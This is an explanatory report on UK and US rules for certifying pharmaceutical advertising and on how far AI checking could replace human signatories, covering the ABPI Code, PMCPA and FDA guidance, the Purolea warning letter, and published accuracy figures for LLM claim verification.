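# Can AI verification replace human reviewers in regulated sectors? Sign-off and accountability in pharmaceutical advertising

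## What is checked before a medicine is advertised, and what does the signature certify?

In several regulated industries, a company may not use certain material until a named person has checked it and signed for it. In United Kingdom pharmaceutical advertising, a doctor or pharmacist signs each item, whether a journal advertisement, a web page or a leaflet that a sales representative leaves with a doctor. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do much of the reading required before signing. This raises the questions of whether a regulator or a company's own auditors would accept an AI system's check in place of a person's, and who is accountable for material that the signatory did not read.

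Both the law and an industry code govern medicine advertising in the UK. The Legal 500, a legal reference guide, gives Part 14 of the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 as the main law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which licenses medicines, oversees these regulations. The industry code is the Code of Practice of the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the companies' trade association. The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), a division of the ABPI that works independently of it, administers the Code and handles complaints. UK companies may not advertise prescription-only medicines to the public, except in vaccination and similar campaigns that health ministers approve, so most of the material is for doctors, nurses, pharmacists and people who buy for the health service. American companies may also advertise prescription-only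 medicines to patients.

### One leaflet, from draft to release

Suppose a company wants to send family doctors a leaflet about a new blood-pressure tablet. (The tablet and its figures are invented.) A marketing team or an outside agency writes the draft, and the company is as responsible for the agency's work as for its own. The leaflet makes ten claims, and the writer links each one to a source, usually a passage in a published trial or in the label. The label is the approved product information that advertising must match. In the UK it is called the summary of product characteristics.

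The rules a reviewer then applies are quite specific. The table compares the ten claims with the requirements in the current edition of the Code (ABPI, 2024).

| Claim in the leaflet | What the reviewer compares it with | Requirement, with its clause |
|---|---|---|
| "For adults with high blood pressure" | The approved use in the label | Not inconsistent with the label (8.5) |
| "One 10 mg tablet a day" | The approved dose in the label | Not inconsistent with the label (8.5) |
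| "Lowered systolic pressure by 12 mmHg" | The result in the trial report | Capable of substantiation (6.2) |
| "Cut the risk of stroke by 30%" | The number of strokes in each arm of the trial | No relative risk without the absolute risk (6.1) |
| "More effective than drug B" | The trial that compared the two, and its statistics | No misleading use of a difference that falls short of statistical significance (6.1) |
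| A bar chart from the trial paper | The original chart | Faithful copy, adequate labels, no misleading scale (6.3) |
| A quotation from a cardiologist | The article, and the author's present opinion | Faithful to the words and to the author's current view (7.1) |
| "Well tolerated" | Side effects in the label and the trials | Reflects the available evidence; no unqualified "safe" (6.4) |
| "New" | The date the tablet became generally available in the UK | Twelve months at most (6.5) |
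| "Costs less than drug B" | Prices at equivalent doses for the same condition | Like compared with like (6.1) |

The draft next goes to reviewers from three departments for what the industry calls medical, legal and regulatory (MLR) review. Their roles vary by company, but roughly, the medical reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the claim, the regulatory reviewer compares the text with the label and the advertising rules, and the legal reviewer looks for liability, including in what the leaflet implies about a competitor. On the stroke claim, the medical reviewer might find that 20 patients in every 1,000 had a stroke on the older treatment and 14 on the new one. The 30% reduction is correct, but the Code also requires the absolute reduction, because the doctor needs to know that the gain is six patients in 1,000. The regulatory reviewer might notice that a new side effect was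 added to the label last month and that the claim "well tolerated" is based on the old version.

The writer revises the material and the reviewers check it again, which may take several rounds. *Reducing the burden on medical signatories*, an article in the trade publication pharmaphorum, describes the same process, from origination and uploading through review and certification to archiving, as often lengthy, complex and painful. Under the Code, companies largely design this process themselves. PMCPA's *Guidelines on Company Procedures Relating to the ABPI Code of Practice* call for written policies and operating procedures as a minimum, which each company adapts to its own arrangements.

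Then comes certification, the formal approval of the finished item. Here the company's discretion narrows a good deal.

### What Clause 8 requires

PMCPA's *Guidance about Certification Including Certification of Multi Company Projects*, an archived document from March 2016, dates the introduction of certification to more than 40 years earlier. It gives the purpose as making sure that someone carefully examines the final form of the material before use, and mentions that certification also reassures people outside the industry. Until 2016, the rule preserved in PMCPA's *Clause 14* required two people to certify material. One had to be a doctor or pharmacist (or a dentist, for dental products), and the other a senior official or another suitably qualified person. Since then, one signature has been enough.

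Under today's Clause 8.1, that one person, known in the industry as the signatory, must be a registered medical practitioner or a UK-registered pharmacist. For a product with only dental uses, a UK-registered dentist may sign instead. A signatory must also have a detailed and up-to-date knowledge of the Code, and the company has to take account of product knowledge, experience inside and outside the industry, length of service and seniority when choosing one. The company must give the names and qualifications of its signatories to both the MHRA and the PMCPA in advance, so it cannot pick a convenient signatory after the event, and it must report changes promptly.

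The person responsible for developing or drawing up the material may not certify it. Clause 8 gives no reason, but a plausible one is that writers tend to read what they meant to write, and a writer with a launch date to meet has a motive for finding the text acceptable. Signatories can still be involved in a project before certification. In its 2016 guidance on joint projects, the PMCPA suggested asking whether they had been involved from the start. A signatory can comment on a draft and certify it later, although it must sometimes be hard to tell heavy comment from authorship.

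The signatory certifies the "final form" of the item, which nobody will amend further. Signing a draft that still needs a small correction does not satisfy the clause. For a printed leaflet, the company may certify the final electronic version, but it may not use the printed copies until someone has examined one and signed to confirm that its content and presentation match what the signatory approved. This person need not be a doctor or pharmacist. The ABPI gives the example of someone with proofreading skills, whereas the 2016 guidance reserved the task for a signatory. Part of the checking has therefore already passed from clinicians to proofreaders, and the clinician's certificate depends partly on their work.

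The idea of a final form is hard to apply to websites, because the content a visitor sees can change between visits. Companies must ensure that dynamic content meets the Code as a standalone item and must consider the context in which it appears, but they do not have to certify every possible combination. This concession is modest, but it is relevant to machine checking because the Code already allows companies to publish some combinations of material that no signatory has seen together.

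The wording of the certificate is in Clause 8.5. The signatory certifies that he or she has examined the final form of the material and believes that it:

- complies with the advertising regulations and the Code;
- is not inconsistent with the marketing authorisation (the licence to sell the medicine) and the summary of product characteristics;
- is "a fair and truthful presentation of the facts about the medicine".

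The phrase "not inconsistent" in this text is looser than "identical". A leaflet may report a trial result that the label omits, provided the result does not conflict with the label. A reviewer therefore cannot check a leaflet only by matching its wording to the label's.

The signatory also vouches for an act, the examination of the material, and for a belief. The certificate is false if the signatory never opened the leaflet, even if the leaflet is flawless. If the signatory read every line with care but missed a wrong dose, the leaflet breaches the Code, but the certificate may still be honest. However accurately other people or software check the leaflet, the statement "I have examined this" is false if the signatory has not examined it.

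The PMCPA treats certification separately from the quality of the claims. Its *Clause 8* page lists twelve recent cases under Clause 8.1, the latest completed on 5 October 2026. Nine of the twelve include a breach of that clause, and five of those nine include no breach of Clause 6, which covers the accuracy of claims. These figures don't measure how often certification fails across the industry, because a case begins only when somebody complains or a company reports itself. The respondent in all twelve cases is a company.

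If the leaflet is still in use, the company must have it certified again within two years. The text can become out of date sooner, because the word "new" is allowed for only twelve months and the label can change at any time. Someone therefore has to check for these errors between certifications. For at least three years after the material is last used, the company must keep the certificate, the material itself, and a record of who received it, how, and when it first went out. The MHRA and the PMCPA can both ask to see these records. There is no time limit on the MHRA's right to ask for details of the advertisement itself, as opposed to the certificate.

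The Code already requires different human checks for different kinds of material, with stricter checks for promotional items. A suitably qualified person who is neither a doctor nor a pharmacist may certify the arrangements for a meeting abroad. Press releases and replies to unsolicited questions from the public need only be examined by a signatory or another qualified person.

Clause 8 does not mention AI, but the PMCPA has addressed the subject elsewhere. The clause is not about to change. In a consultation notice on its own procedures, PMCPA (2026) expected to start discussing a Code update with the industry in late 2026 and to do the main work during 2027.

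### The American arrangement

American companies also put their leaflets through MLR review to stay within the federal advertising rules, although those rules do not require it. The regulation on *Prescription Drug Advertising*, section 202.1 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, has detailed provisions on what an advertisement may contain, including type size, misleading graphs and quotations out of context. It does not require a named signatory or a company review committee.

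The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) polices prescription drug promotion through its Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP). According to FDA's *OPDP Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the agency does not approve promotional material before use, except in rare instances. Instead, section 314.81 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Other postmarketing reports*, requires the company to submit specimens when the material is first disseminated or published, along with a completed Form FDA 2253 and the product's current professional labeling. Doctors may therefore receive a leaflet before an FDA reviewer sees it.

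(American usage has a trap here. Section 202.1 reserves the word "advertisement" for material in journals, newspapers, broadcasts and the like, while brochures and the "detailing pieces" that sales representatives carry count as "labeling". The blood-pressure leaflet would be promotional labeling, and the full package insert would have to accompany it. Form FDA 2253 covers both kinds.)

In some exceptional cases, companies must send promotional material to the FDA before using it. The most common exception covers drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA allows onto the market for serious conditions on earlier evidence than usual. Under section 314.550 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Promotional materials*, the company must submit everything it plans to use in the first 120 days after approval while the FDA is still reviewing the drug. After those 120 days, it must submit each item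 at least 30 days before first use. Section 601.45, *Promotional materials*, has the same wording for biological products. Both sections require companies to submit material in advance, but not to obtain approval for it.

The requirement for true prior approval is much narrower. Section 202.1 imposes it when three conditions are met: information that a drug may cause deaths or serious damage has not yet been widely published in the medical literature; the FDA has told the company to include that information in its advertisements; and the company has failed to present an adequate plan for doing so. The requirement ends once the danger is widely known. The FDA can also require prior approval as part of a compliance action.

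Companies may ask the FDA for an opinion beforehand. For the core materials of a product launch, the agency aims to answer within 45 calendar days, after a five-day screening, unless it needs to consult experts outside OPDP. It requires companies to annotate these submissions to show the support for each claim, the same matching of claims to sources that the writer of the British leaflet did at the outset. If the agency gives a favourable answer and later changes its mind, it allows the company a reasonable time to correct the advertisement before taking any regulatory action.

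Otherwise, enforcement comes after the advertisement has run. Under section 202.1, an advertisement that breaks the rules makes stocks of the drug "misbranded", a status that federal drug law applies to the goods themselves. Enforcement varies over time and is currently strict. Tiber Creek Group's *FDA Regulation of DTC Drug Advertising* (2026), a consultancy's summary, reports that since September 2025 the FDA has promised "aggressive" enforcement against unlawful consumer advertising, new rulemaking on risk information in broadcast advertisements, and wider oversight of social media.

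In the UK, the MHRA vets certain material before issue, under its *Guidance on the vetting of promotional material for medicines* (2023). For most items, though, the UK relies on a named professional within the company before release, whereas the US relies on an outside regulator after release.

### Three jobs in one signature

When the signatory certifies the blood-pressure leaflet, he or she does three different things at once.

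The most tangible task is finding errors. Reviewers check whether the dose is right, whether the chart matches the paper, and whether the tablet reached the market less than a year ago. Somebody can look up the answer to each of these questions. A company can divide this work among several people, have it done twice, and count how many mistakes got through.

Judging whether the whole leaflet is fair is harder to divide into separate checks. All ten claims might be correct while the leaflet still misleads, because the benefits fill three pages in large coloured type and the side effects appear in pale grey at the back. Clause 6.1 prohibits companies from misleading by "undue emphasis" and requires material to be complete enough for readers to form their own opinion of the medicine's value. The American regulation requires a "fair balance" between effectiveness and risk, and lists typography,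 layout, contrast and white space among the things that can upset it. In an FDA example, the words "benefits" and "disadvantages" are the same point size, but colour and contrast make the first far more noticeable. A reviewer checking claims one by one would miss this. For the same reason, the PMCPA's 2016 guidance told companies to certify each size and layout of an advertisement separately.

Accepting responsibility determines who must answer for the leaflet if it turns out to be wrong, and presumably makes that person more careful beforehand, but it adds no information about the leaflet. In the UK, several parties hold this responsibility. The signatory puts their name to the item. A senior employee, by default the chief executive or equivalent, is responsible for the company's compliance with the Code. The company is responsible for the acts and omissions of its staff, even when they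 act against instructions. American advertising law holds the company responsible and does not require a named professional to sign.

That contrast and the British print check, in which a proofreader compares the copies and a clinician certifies the content, are some evidence that the jobs can be done separately. There is a respectable argument against separating them further. A person who has not gone through the claims is badly placed to judge the whole leaflet, since its fairness depends partly on how strong the evidence behind each claim is. And a person who accepts responsibility for work they had no real chance to examine is offering little more than a name. Clause 8.5 reflects this view by requiring signatories to base their belief on their own examination. Anyone who proposes to hand part of the work to a machine has to say which job the machine would take over and what the human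 who keeps the others would need to have seen.

AI verification is a check by an AI system of whether material meets stated requirements. It is a separate task from drafting, even if the same model can do both, and the rule that authors cannot certify their own work suggests at least one reason to keep the two separate. Rubber-stamping is approving something without doing the examination that the approval implies. A human signatory with a long queue can do this without any AI involved.

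Two measures describe how well a checker, human or machine, finds errors. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the checker detects. Precision is the share of the checker's flags that are real errors. Suppose a batch of leaflets contains 1,000 claims, 50 of which are wrong, and a checker flags 60 claims, of which 40 are wrong. Its sensitivity is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and its precision is 40 out of 60, or about 67%. The ten errors it missed go to print, and someone has spent time reviewing 20 false alarms.

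Neither figure is useful without the other. A checker that flagged all 1,000 claims would have a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of 5%, but reviewers would still have to check every claim. Precision is much easier to measure, because a company can go through the flags and see which were right. To measure sensitivity, it must also know about the errors that nobody flagged. One way to estimate sensitivity is to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the material and count how many the checker finds.

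## Do today's rules allow AI to do the checking?

A UK drug company may use AI to help check an advertisement, but if the item needs a certificate, a person must also check it and sign the certificate. US advertising rules do not specify who must check, so a company there could in principle rely on AI alone, though it would be responsible for any errors the AI missed.

### What the PMCPA allows

The main UK text is a short website answer by PMCPA (2025), from June 2025 and still current at the end of August 2026. The PMCPA was asked about using AI to help review promotional material, and it raises no objection. The Code's requirements for accuracy and balance still apply, and a company that uses AI keeps all its responsibilities. The PMCPA adds that requirements such as certification under Clause 8 "cannot be fulfilled solely by the use of AI".

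The word "solely" rules out AI as the signatory, which the Code had already done by requiring a registered doctor or pharmacist. It does not settle how much the signatory must still do after the software has finished. Suppose a program has compared all ten claims in the blood-pressure leaflet with their sources and found nothing wrong. If the signatory looks only at the program's pass mark, they have not examined the leaflet, and the certificate is false. If they read the leaflet and reopen all ten sources, they have met Clause 8 under any interpretation. It is less clear whether they have met it if they read the whole leaflet, open three of the sources, and rely on the program for the other seven.

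The PMCPA does not address whether a signatory may rely on a program to check a leaflet's references. The Code arguably permits it. Clause 8.5 requires the signatory to examine the final form of the material, which means the leaflet and not the papers it cites, and signatories have long relied on medical reviewers to check references. But the signatory also certifies that they believe the leaflet is fair and truthful, and that belief is poorly founded if it depends on a program and nobody knows how often the program misses errors. The same is true of relying on a human reviewer whose error rate nobody has measured, although that reviewer can at least explain what they checked.

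Most of the checking takes place earlier, in MLR review, where companies have more freedom because they largely design the process themselves. The supplementary information to Clause 6.1 in PMCPA's *2024 ABPI Code* (2024) requires a statistical appraisal of figures before a company uses them, but does not specify who should carry it out.

The table applies this to different checks. The last column is an interpretation of the Code's wording, since the PMCPA has not ruled on each case.

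| Check | Who must do it under the Code | Could AI be the only checker? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing claims with sources before certification | The company decides | Yes, if a signatory still examines the final item |
| Statistical appraisal of figures | Not specified | Yes, on the same condition |
| Certifying a promotional item | A registered doctor or pharmacist (a dentist for dental products) | No |
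| Comparing printed copies with the certified file | A signatory or another appropriately qualified person | No |
| Examining a press release | A signatory or another appropriately qualified person | No |
| Checking each possible combination of dynamic web content | Nobody has to certify each one | Yes, as an addition to the required checks |

The PMCPA also expects companies that use AI to have policies governing it, train their staff, carry out a risk assessment tailored to the use, and consider other laws that may apply. It suggests that companies may find the AI principles and toolkit of the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers & Associations (IFPMA), the industry's global trade body, useful for their internal assessment. However, it does not make the IFPMA's principles part of the Code.

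If a complaint involves AI, the PMCPA's Panel may take the company's processes and governance into account, but the PMCPA does not say how these would affect the ruling. Good governance might count in the company's favour when the software misses an error, or poor governance might lead to a further breach, for instance of the duty to maintain high standards.

It may also be rare for the Panel to learn that AI was involved. According to the PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025*, the Panel decides cases on evidence from both parties, and the complainant has to prove the complaint on the balance of probabilities. A doctor who complains about a leaflet can see a wrong dose but cannot see whether a person or a program missed it. The Panel would usually have to learn this from the company's response, an employee or an audit. The PMCPA's Appeal Board can order an audit as an additional sanction, but the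 PMCPA carried out only one audit in 2025, when it issued 161 rulings. Most companies' AI checking systems will therefore be examined in detail only by their own auditors.

The PMCPA's answer on AI is guidance, so the PMCPA can revise it without changing the Code. Changing the Code takes longer. When the ABPI last made changes of this kind, for the 2019 edition, PMLive's *UK pharma Code of Practice to change with digital times* described an open consultation, agreement by the ABPI Board, and then a vote by the ABPI and its member companies. The PMCPA could therefore give a more permissive answer before the next Code, but that answer could not remove the requirement for a doctor or pharmacist to certify.

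### Where the Code has already relaxed its checks

The ABPI has reduced the signatory's work before, and the earlier changes show which kinds of checking it was willing to give up.

In 2019 the Code began to allow non-signatories to check printed copies. The ABPI had proposed this in 2018 as one of 45 amendments, and PMLive presented it as a way to free up companies' compliance process. Jean Woolcock, a consultant and medical signatory, told pharmaphorum that the print check had never been a compliance check, "only an identity one".

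That description seems right, because the person checking the print has to decide whether two documents are the same, which takes careful attention but no medical judgment. The 2019 text that PMCPA keeps online required the qualified person to check and sign the printed item, and the current Code is more explicit that the task is a comparison.

The ABPI also expects companies to match the person to the task. It says that the proofreader who checks a printed leaflet would be unlikely to have the skills to examine market research material. The same principle makes sense for software, because a program that compares two files reliably may be poor at judging whether a questionnaire is disguised promotion. However, the Code still requires a person for both tasks. Software can help compare two versions of a document, which is probably the most mechanical check in the process, but a human must examine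 the printed copy and sign.

The rule for websites changed differently. PMCPA's 2015 text required dynamic content to meet the Code both on its own and in context, and its *Guidance about Certification* (2016) used the same wording. Today's looser rule, with its concession on combinations, had appeared by the 2019 edition.

Companies needed the concession because a few pieces of text can combine into too many pages for a signatory to check. Suppose the company builds a web page about its tablet with five panels, each showing one of four pieces of text. The company has 20 pieces to certify, but visitors could see 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 different pages. At ten minutes a page, a signatory would need about 170 hours to look at them all, and would have to start again whenever the marketing team replaced a piece.

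Under the concession, a signatory still certifies the pieces but no longer has to certify each finished page as a whole. This is a bigger step than the print concession, because judging a whole page takes medical knowledge and judgement about balance. One of the 1,024 pages might show benefits in four panels and mention side effects only in the fifth, even though every piece on it is accurate. The ABPI presumably gave up this check because nobody could do it, rather than because it thought the check unimportant.

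A company could use AI verification here without any change to the Code. Software could screen all 1,024 pages and flag those that look unbalanced, so that a signatory could examine them. This would add a check where the Code does not now require one, and the signatory would still have certified every piece.

The concession has limits, however. A signatory can certify 20 fixed pieces of text, but if a promotional chatbot writes a new reply for each doctor, the signatory cannot certify the reply's final form because it does not exist until the doctor asks a question. For interactive systems, the Code also requires companies either to have a written transcript available or to certify a write-protected copy. It is hard to see how freely generated promotional text could meet these conditions.

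The PMCPA has been more cautious about different screens. Its *Does material have to be certified for each platform it appears on* (2025), another answer from June 2025, says that a company does not normally need separate certificates for computer, tablet and phone if the content is the same and only the navigation differs, but does need them if the text, artwork or overall impression differs substantively. Even where one certificate is enough, the signatory should review how the material looks on each commonly used device.

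Companies may not use the freedom a new rule gives them. The Code has allowed a single signatory since 2016. At the end of 2018, CompliMed, a consultancy, asked seven companies whether they had made the change, and only one had done so fully, according to pharmaphorum. Those that kept two signatories said they wanted to share accountability with the commercial side, or mentioned internal attitudes to risk and external scrutiny of compliance. The survey is old and very small, but it suggests that many companies would keep their human reviewers for some time if the PMCPA allowed AI to do more of the checking.

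### American rules and the lack of guidance

The federal advertising rules do not require companies to review their advertisements or have anyone sign them off, so they contain no human check for AI to replace. They require the advertisement itself to be truthful and balanced. A company could use AI as its only checker without breaking the rules, but a misleading claim that the AI missed would put the company in breach.

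As of March 2026, the FDA had issued no guideline on AI in promotion, according to Jason Cober, who spent 17 years at the agency, including eight as a lead project manager in OPDP. *Experts offer tips for using AI for drug advertising and promotion* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported his remarks from a conference in Baltimore that month. The FDA's January 2025 guidance on AI concerned drug development, so companies "have to make inferences", in Cober's words, about what the agency thinks of AI in promotion.

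Cober and his fellow speaker, Virginia Foley, both work for regulatory and compliance firms, so they have an interest in telling companies that the rules are unclear and that they need good advice. But Cober's time in OPDP makes him a credible source on the lack of guidance. Although companies cannot break an AI rule that does not exist, they also cannot defend themselves by showing that they followed one.

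Foley said companies want the help anyway because the number of channels keeps growing, with short videos, emails, and advertisements personalised for particular doctors, while regulatory budgets do not keep pace. She proposes building advertisements from "atomic content", small, self-contained units that a company can reuse across channels. The method resembles the British certification of web content in pieces and has the same weakness, since approved units can add up to an unbalanced whole. No American rule specifies which combinations someone must review.

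Cober was positive about using AI to find trends in FDA letters, but less so about relying on it for detail. He had given a warning letter to two general-purpose chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude, and neither detected that the FDA had underlined some of the text for emphasis. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that a program can process every word of a document and still miss something the author meant readers to see.

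### The Purolea letter

The closest thing to an FDA ruling on AI and human review comes from drug manufacturing. FDA's *Warning Letter Purolea Cosmetics Lab MARCS-CMS 722591* (2026), dated 2 April, went to a homeopathic drug manufacturer in Livonia, Michigan. The trade magazine Manufacturing Chemist reports that the letter is believed to be the first FDA enforcement action to cite misuse of AI as a manufacturing deficiency.

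Purolea also had serious problems unrelated to AI. When investigators visited in October 2025, they saw insects, filth and leaves in several areas of the building. The company had released products without testing them for harmful microorganisms, had not tested its ingredients properly, and had not made sure anyone reviewed batch records before release. It also sold products for shingles and genital herpes that the FDA considered unapproved new drugs. By the time of the letter, the company had stopped making drugs.

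During the inspection, Purolea told the investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had written its product specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which set out how to make each product. Purolea had not reviewed these documents for accuracy and compliance, and the FDA treated this as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c). That rule makes a manufacturer's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect drug quality. The FDA did not object to a company using AI as an aid in writing such documents.

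The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed its products without process validation, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces a drug of the right quality. Another regulation, 21 CFR 211.100, requires this validation. When the investigators pointed this out, the company said it had not known about the requirement because, in the words of the FDA's letter, the AI agent "never told you it was required".

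This exchange illustrates a difficulty in reviewing AI output. A reviewer can find a wrong number by comparing it with the source, but will notice a missing requirement only if they already know the rule. ISPE, an association for pharmaceutical engineering, writes in its blog that nobody at Purolea reviewed the output or knew the manufacturing rules well enough to recognise the errors. In advertising, a leaflet might give the 30% reduction in strokes but leave out the absolute figures. A reviewer who did not know the Code would miss the omission because the percentage itself is correct.

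The FDA then said that if Purolea resumes production and uses AI for this work, "an authorized human representative" of its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendations from an AI agent. The word "recommendations" extends this requirement beyond drafting. If one AI system wrote a procedure and another checked it and recommended approval, a human would have to clear that recommendation too. The FDA did not say what the review must involve, so a person might have to reread the procedure line by line, or might be able to rely on evidence that the checking system works.

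The FDA's letter also criticised Purolea for relying on its suppliers' certificates of analysis, which report the supplier's own tests of an ingredient, without establishing at appropriate intervals that those results were reliable. The company also had to test the identity of the ingredients itself. So the FDA does allow manufacturers to rely partly on somebody else's check, provided that they have evidence of its quality and keep that evidence up to date. The FDA did not apply this reasoning to AI, and a supplier's laboratory differs from a language model in many ways.

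### Why a manufacturing letter matters for advertising

The Purolea letter does not bind advertisers. The FDA based it on the manufacturing regulations and the law against adulterated drugs, while an unlawful advertisement makes a drug misbranded under separate provisions. The heads of the Office of Manufacturing Quality and the Office of Unapproved Drugs and Labeling Compliance signed it, and nobody from OPDP did. Even for manufacturers, a warning letter concerns one company's violations and does not have the status of a regulation.

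The larger difference is that manufacturing law already assigned the work to humans. It required Purolea to have a quality unit that approved procedures, so when the company let AI write its procedures and did not review them, the FDA could cite a neglected duty. American advertising law has no equivalent of the quality unit, so OPDP could not make the same finding against a company whose leaflets no human had read.

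Nevertheless, the letter is evidence of how the FDA thinks. ISPE argues that the agency was applying its existing standard rather than creating a new one for AI. PharmTech (2026) interprets the case similarly, saying that companies may draft with AI but must put the resulting document through the normal quality controls. If OPDP followed this approach, it would ask whether the advertisement met the existing rules on truthfulness and balance, and it would be unlikely to accept approval by software as an excuse. The same approach would lead the PMCPA to ask about the human check as well, because the existing UK standard includes examination by a signatory.

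Purolea is also an easy case. The company had no working review system, and it had used AI to write the documents, with no sign that anyone had used AI to verify them. The FDA has not yet said whether it would accept AI checking of advertising by a company that had tested its software, recorded the results, and kept trained people to deal with the difficult items.

### The FDA's own use of AI

The FDA uses AI itself. In June 2025 it announced Elsa, a tool to speed up its product reviews. In September 2025, when it announced its campaign against misleading drug advertising, it said it was already using AI and other technology to monitor and review advertisements.

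Counts of FDA letters vary enormously, mainly because they cover different kinds of letter. The September announcement covered thousands of letters warning companies to remove misleading advertisements, and about 100 cease-and-desist letters to companies whose advertisements the agency considered deceptive. Cober's figure in March 2026 was 84 recent untitled letters from OPDP, which notify a company of a particular violation but are less severe than warning letters. His figure is the most useful for judging how often OPDP objected to specific material, but Eglovitch gives no start date for it, so it can't be divided between 2025 and 2026. Adding the three figures together could count some letters more than once.

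None of these figures shows how many violations AI found. "We don't know how they are using Elsa," Cober said. It is unclear whether OPDP uses Elsa or another system on advertisements, and whether the software only selects material for staff to read or also drafts objections. Its sensitivity and precision are also unknown. Cober advised companies to ask the agency at their meetings about drug applications, though he accepted that they might not get an answer. He said that in his time at OPDP, companies' questions had helped it understand what they were struggling with.

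The FDA's use of AI to search for suspicious advertisements doesn't mean it would accept a company's use of AI to clear them, because software can be good enough for the first task but not the second. If the FDA's monitoring program wrongly flags an advertisement, a reviewer can look at it and drop the matter, and if the program misses one, the agency is no worse off than before. If a company's only checker misses an error, doctors or patients read it.

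The monitoring may still change what companies do. They already send the FDA their promotional material when they first use it, and a program could read far more of it than OPDP's staff can. A company that expects the regulator to scan everything has a good reason to run a similar scan first.

### A person, a body or a result

Other countries divide the work differently, and the room for AI depends on what exactly the law asks for.

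Section 74a of Germany's Medicines Act requires a company that markets medicines to appoint a person with the necessary expertise and reliability as its information officer. This officer is responsible for making sure that advertising agrees with the marketing authorisation. The section requires that result, but it does not require a certificate showing that each item was examined. On its wording, a German information officer would have more freedom than a British signatory to use software for the checking, as long as the advertising turned out to be correct. Whether an authority would consider that responsible conduct would probably depend on how well the officer had supervised the system.

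In France, Article L. 5122-9 of the Public Health Code requires advertising to health professionals to have prior authorisation, known as a *visa de publicité*, from ANSM, the public medicines agency. A company can use AI to prepare its application and find errors before the agency does, but the software cannot grant the visa. AI could replace human review at this stage only if ANSM adopted it.

In Canada, the Pharmaceutical Advertising Advisory Board reviews advertising to health professionals before companies use it. Federal law does not require this review, but the code of Innovative Medicines Canada, the research-based industry's trade association, requires it of member companies. As in France, a company's own AI check can precede the outside review but not replace it. The Canadian arrangement is easier to change because the industry could alter its code without new legislation, although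 it would need to keep the confidence of Health Canada, the federal regulator.

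## What can AI check in a medicine advertisement, and how accurately?

AI can check most of the factual content of a medicine advertisement, including doses, trial results, references and required statements, but in published tests it has missed many errors of certain kinds. It is much less clear whether AI can detect when accurate statements together make an advertisement misleading, and regulators and lawyers disagree about this. The main figures comparing AI with human reviewers of medicine advertising come from a company that sells an AI review system.

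Most review systems combine a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with ordinary programs that search and match text. Some of the work is lookup, where the program only has to find an answer in a document. Some is comparison, where the program decides whether two passages agree. The rest is judgement, on which two competent reviewers could reasonably differ. The table applies these categories to the blood-pressure leaflet.

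| Step | Kind of work | Example from the leaflet | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the layout | Mostly lookup | Which small print belongs to which headline | The software attaches a footnote to the wrong claim |
| List the claims | Lookup, with judgement in unclear cases | Ten written claims, and perhaps another in a photograph | A claim missing from the list gets no check |
| Find each reference | Lookup | The trial paper behind "12 mmHg" | The software opens the wrong paper, or only its abstract |
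| Compare claim and reference | Lookup for the number, comparison for the meaning | Whether 12 mmHg was the result for the 10 mg dose | The number is right but belongs to another group of patients |
| Compare with the label | Comparison | Dose, approved use and side effects | The software uses an old label, or flags a harmless abbreviation |
| Look for missing information | Lookup, once the rule is known | The absolute risk that must accompany "30%" | The software never applies the relevant rule |
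| Assess the balance | Judgement | Three pages of benefits, with side effects in pale grey | Each part passes but the whole misleads |

The system then reports its findings to a reviewer, usually as a list of flags with the evidence for each.

### From a page to a list of claims

A leaflet often reaches the system as a PDF, which stores text mainly by its position on the page, so the software has to work out the reading order, the footnotes and the scale of any chart. A mistake in this step carries through to every later one. The software may also lose visual emphasis such as underlining, as happened in Cober's test of two chatbots.

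*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a test of how well LLMs support clinical statements with exact quotations, describes one way to list claims. An ordinary program removes the citation markers, records their positions and splits the text into sentences. An LLM then selects the sentences that contain at least one checkable clinical claim. In the main version of the test, each citation counts only for the nearest selected sentence before it.

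This method suits ordinary prose better than advertising. The sentence "New once-daily tablet cuts strokes by 30%" contains three claims, and the reference number at the end may support only the last. Some claims contain no words, so a program that splits text into sentences would miss them. In a February 2026 letter, the FDA treated a picture of an elderly man walking his dog as a claim about quality of life, according to *New U.S. FDA Letter Contradicts Decades-Old Precedent on Prescription Drug Promotion* (2026), a critical commentary by the law firm Sidley.

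The final report would not show such a gap, so a reviewer should look over the list of claims before trusting the results. The company can also have the writer link every claim to its source, as in the leaflet, so that the software only has to test the links instead of guessing them.

### Does the source support the claim?

Numbers and exact quotations are the easiest to check. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an AI system that carries out research and checks each type of claim with a different rule. For a number, a program tests whether it matches the cited evidence within a set tolerance, allowing for conversions such as 0.3 to 30%. For a citation, the system confirms that the cited work is in the bibliography, then uses an LLM to check whether the abstract supports the statement.

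An abstract may not contain enough detail to check a claim. The leaflet's 12 mmHg might be the result for patients on 20 mg a day, while the leaflet promotes 10 mg, and the abstract might not report the two doses separately. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) proposes checking the abstract first, then the full text if necessary. Even then, finding "12 mmHg" in the paper doesn't show that it applies to the 10 mg dose. *Verifiable by Construction* therefore uses one test for whether the quotation is in the source and another, judged by an LLM, for how much of the claim the quotation supports.

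The most useful measurement of how often an LLM gets that second test wrong is in *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in papers written by AI research agents. Human annotators judged whether they could trace the number in each of 211 claims to its source. An LLM given the same evidence accepted 95% of the traceable claims, and about 89% of the claims it accepted were traceable.

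Those figures measure how well the LLM recognises good claims, but a reviewer of advertising mainly needs it to catch bad ones. The LLM accepted 19 of the 53 claims that were not traceable, so its sensitivity to errors was 64% (34 of 53). All 19 misses were among the 47 claims that had the wrong source, as would happen if a leaflet took a figure from one trial and cited another. The LLM raised few false alarms. The published figures imply about eight, which would make roughly four in five of its flags correct.

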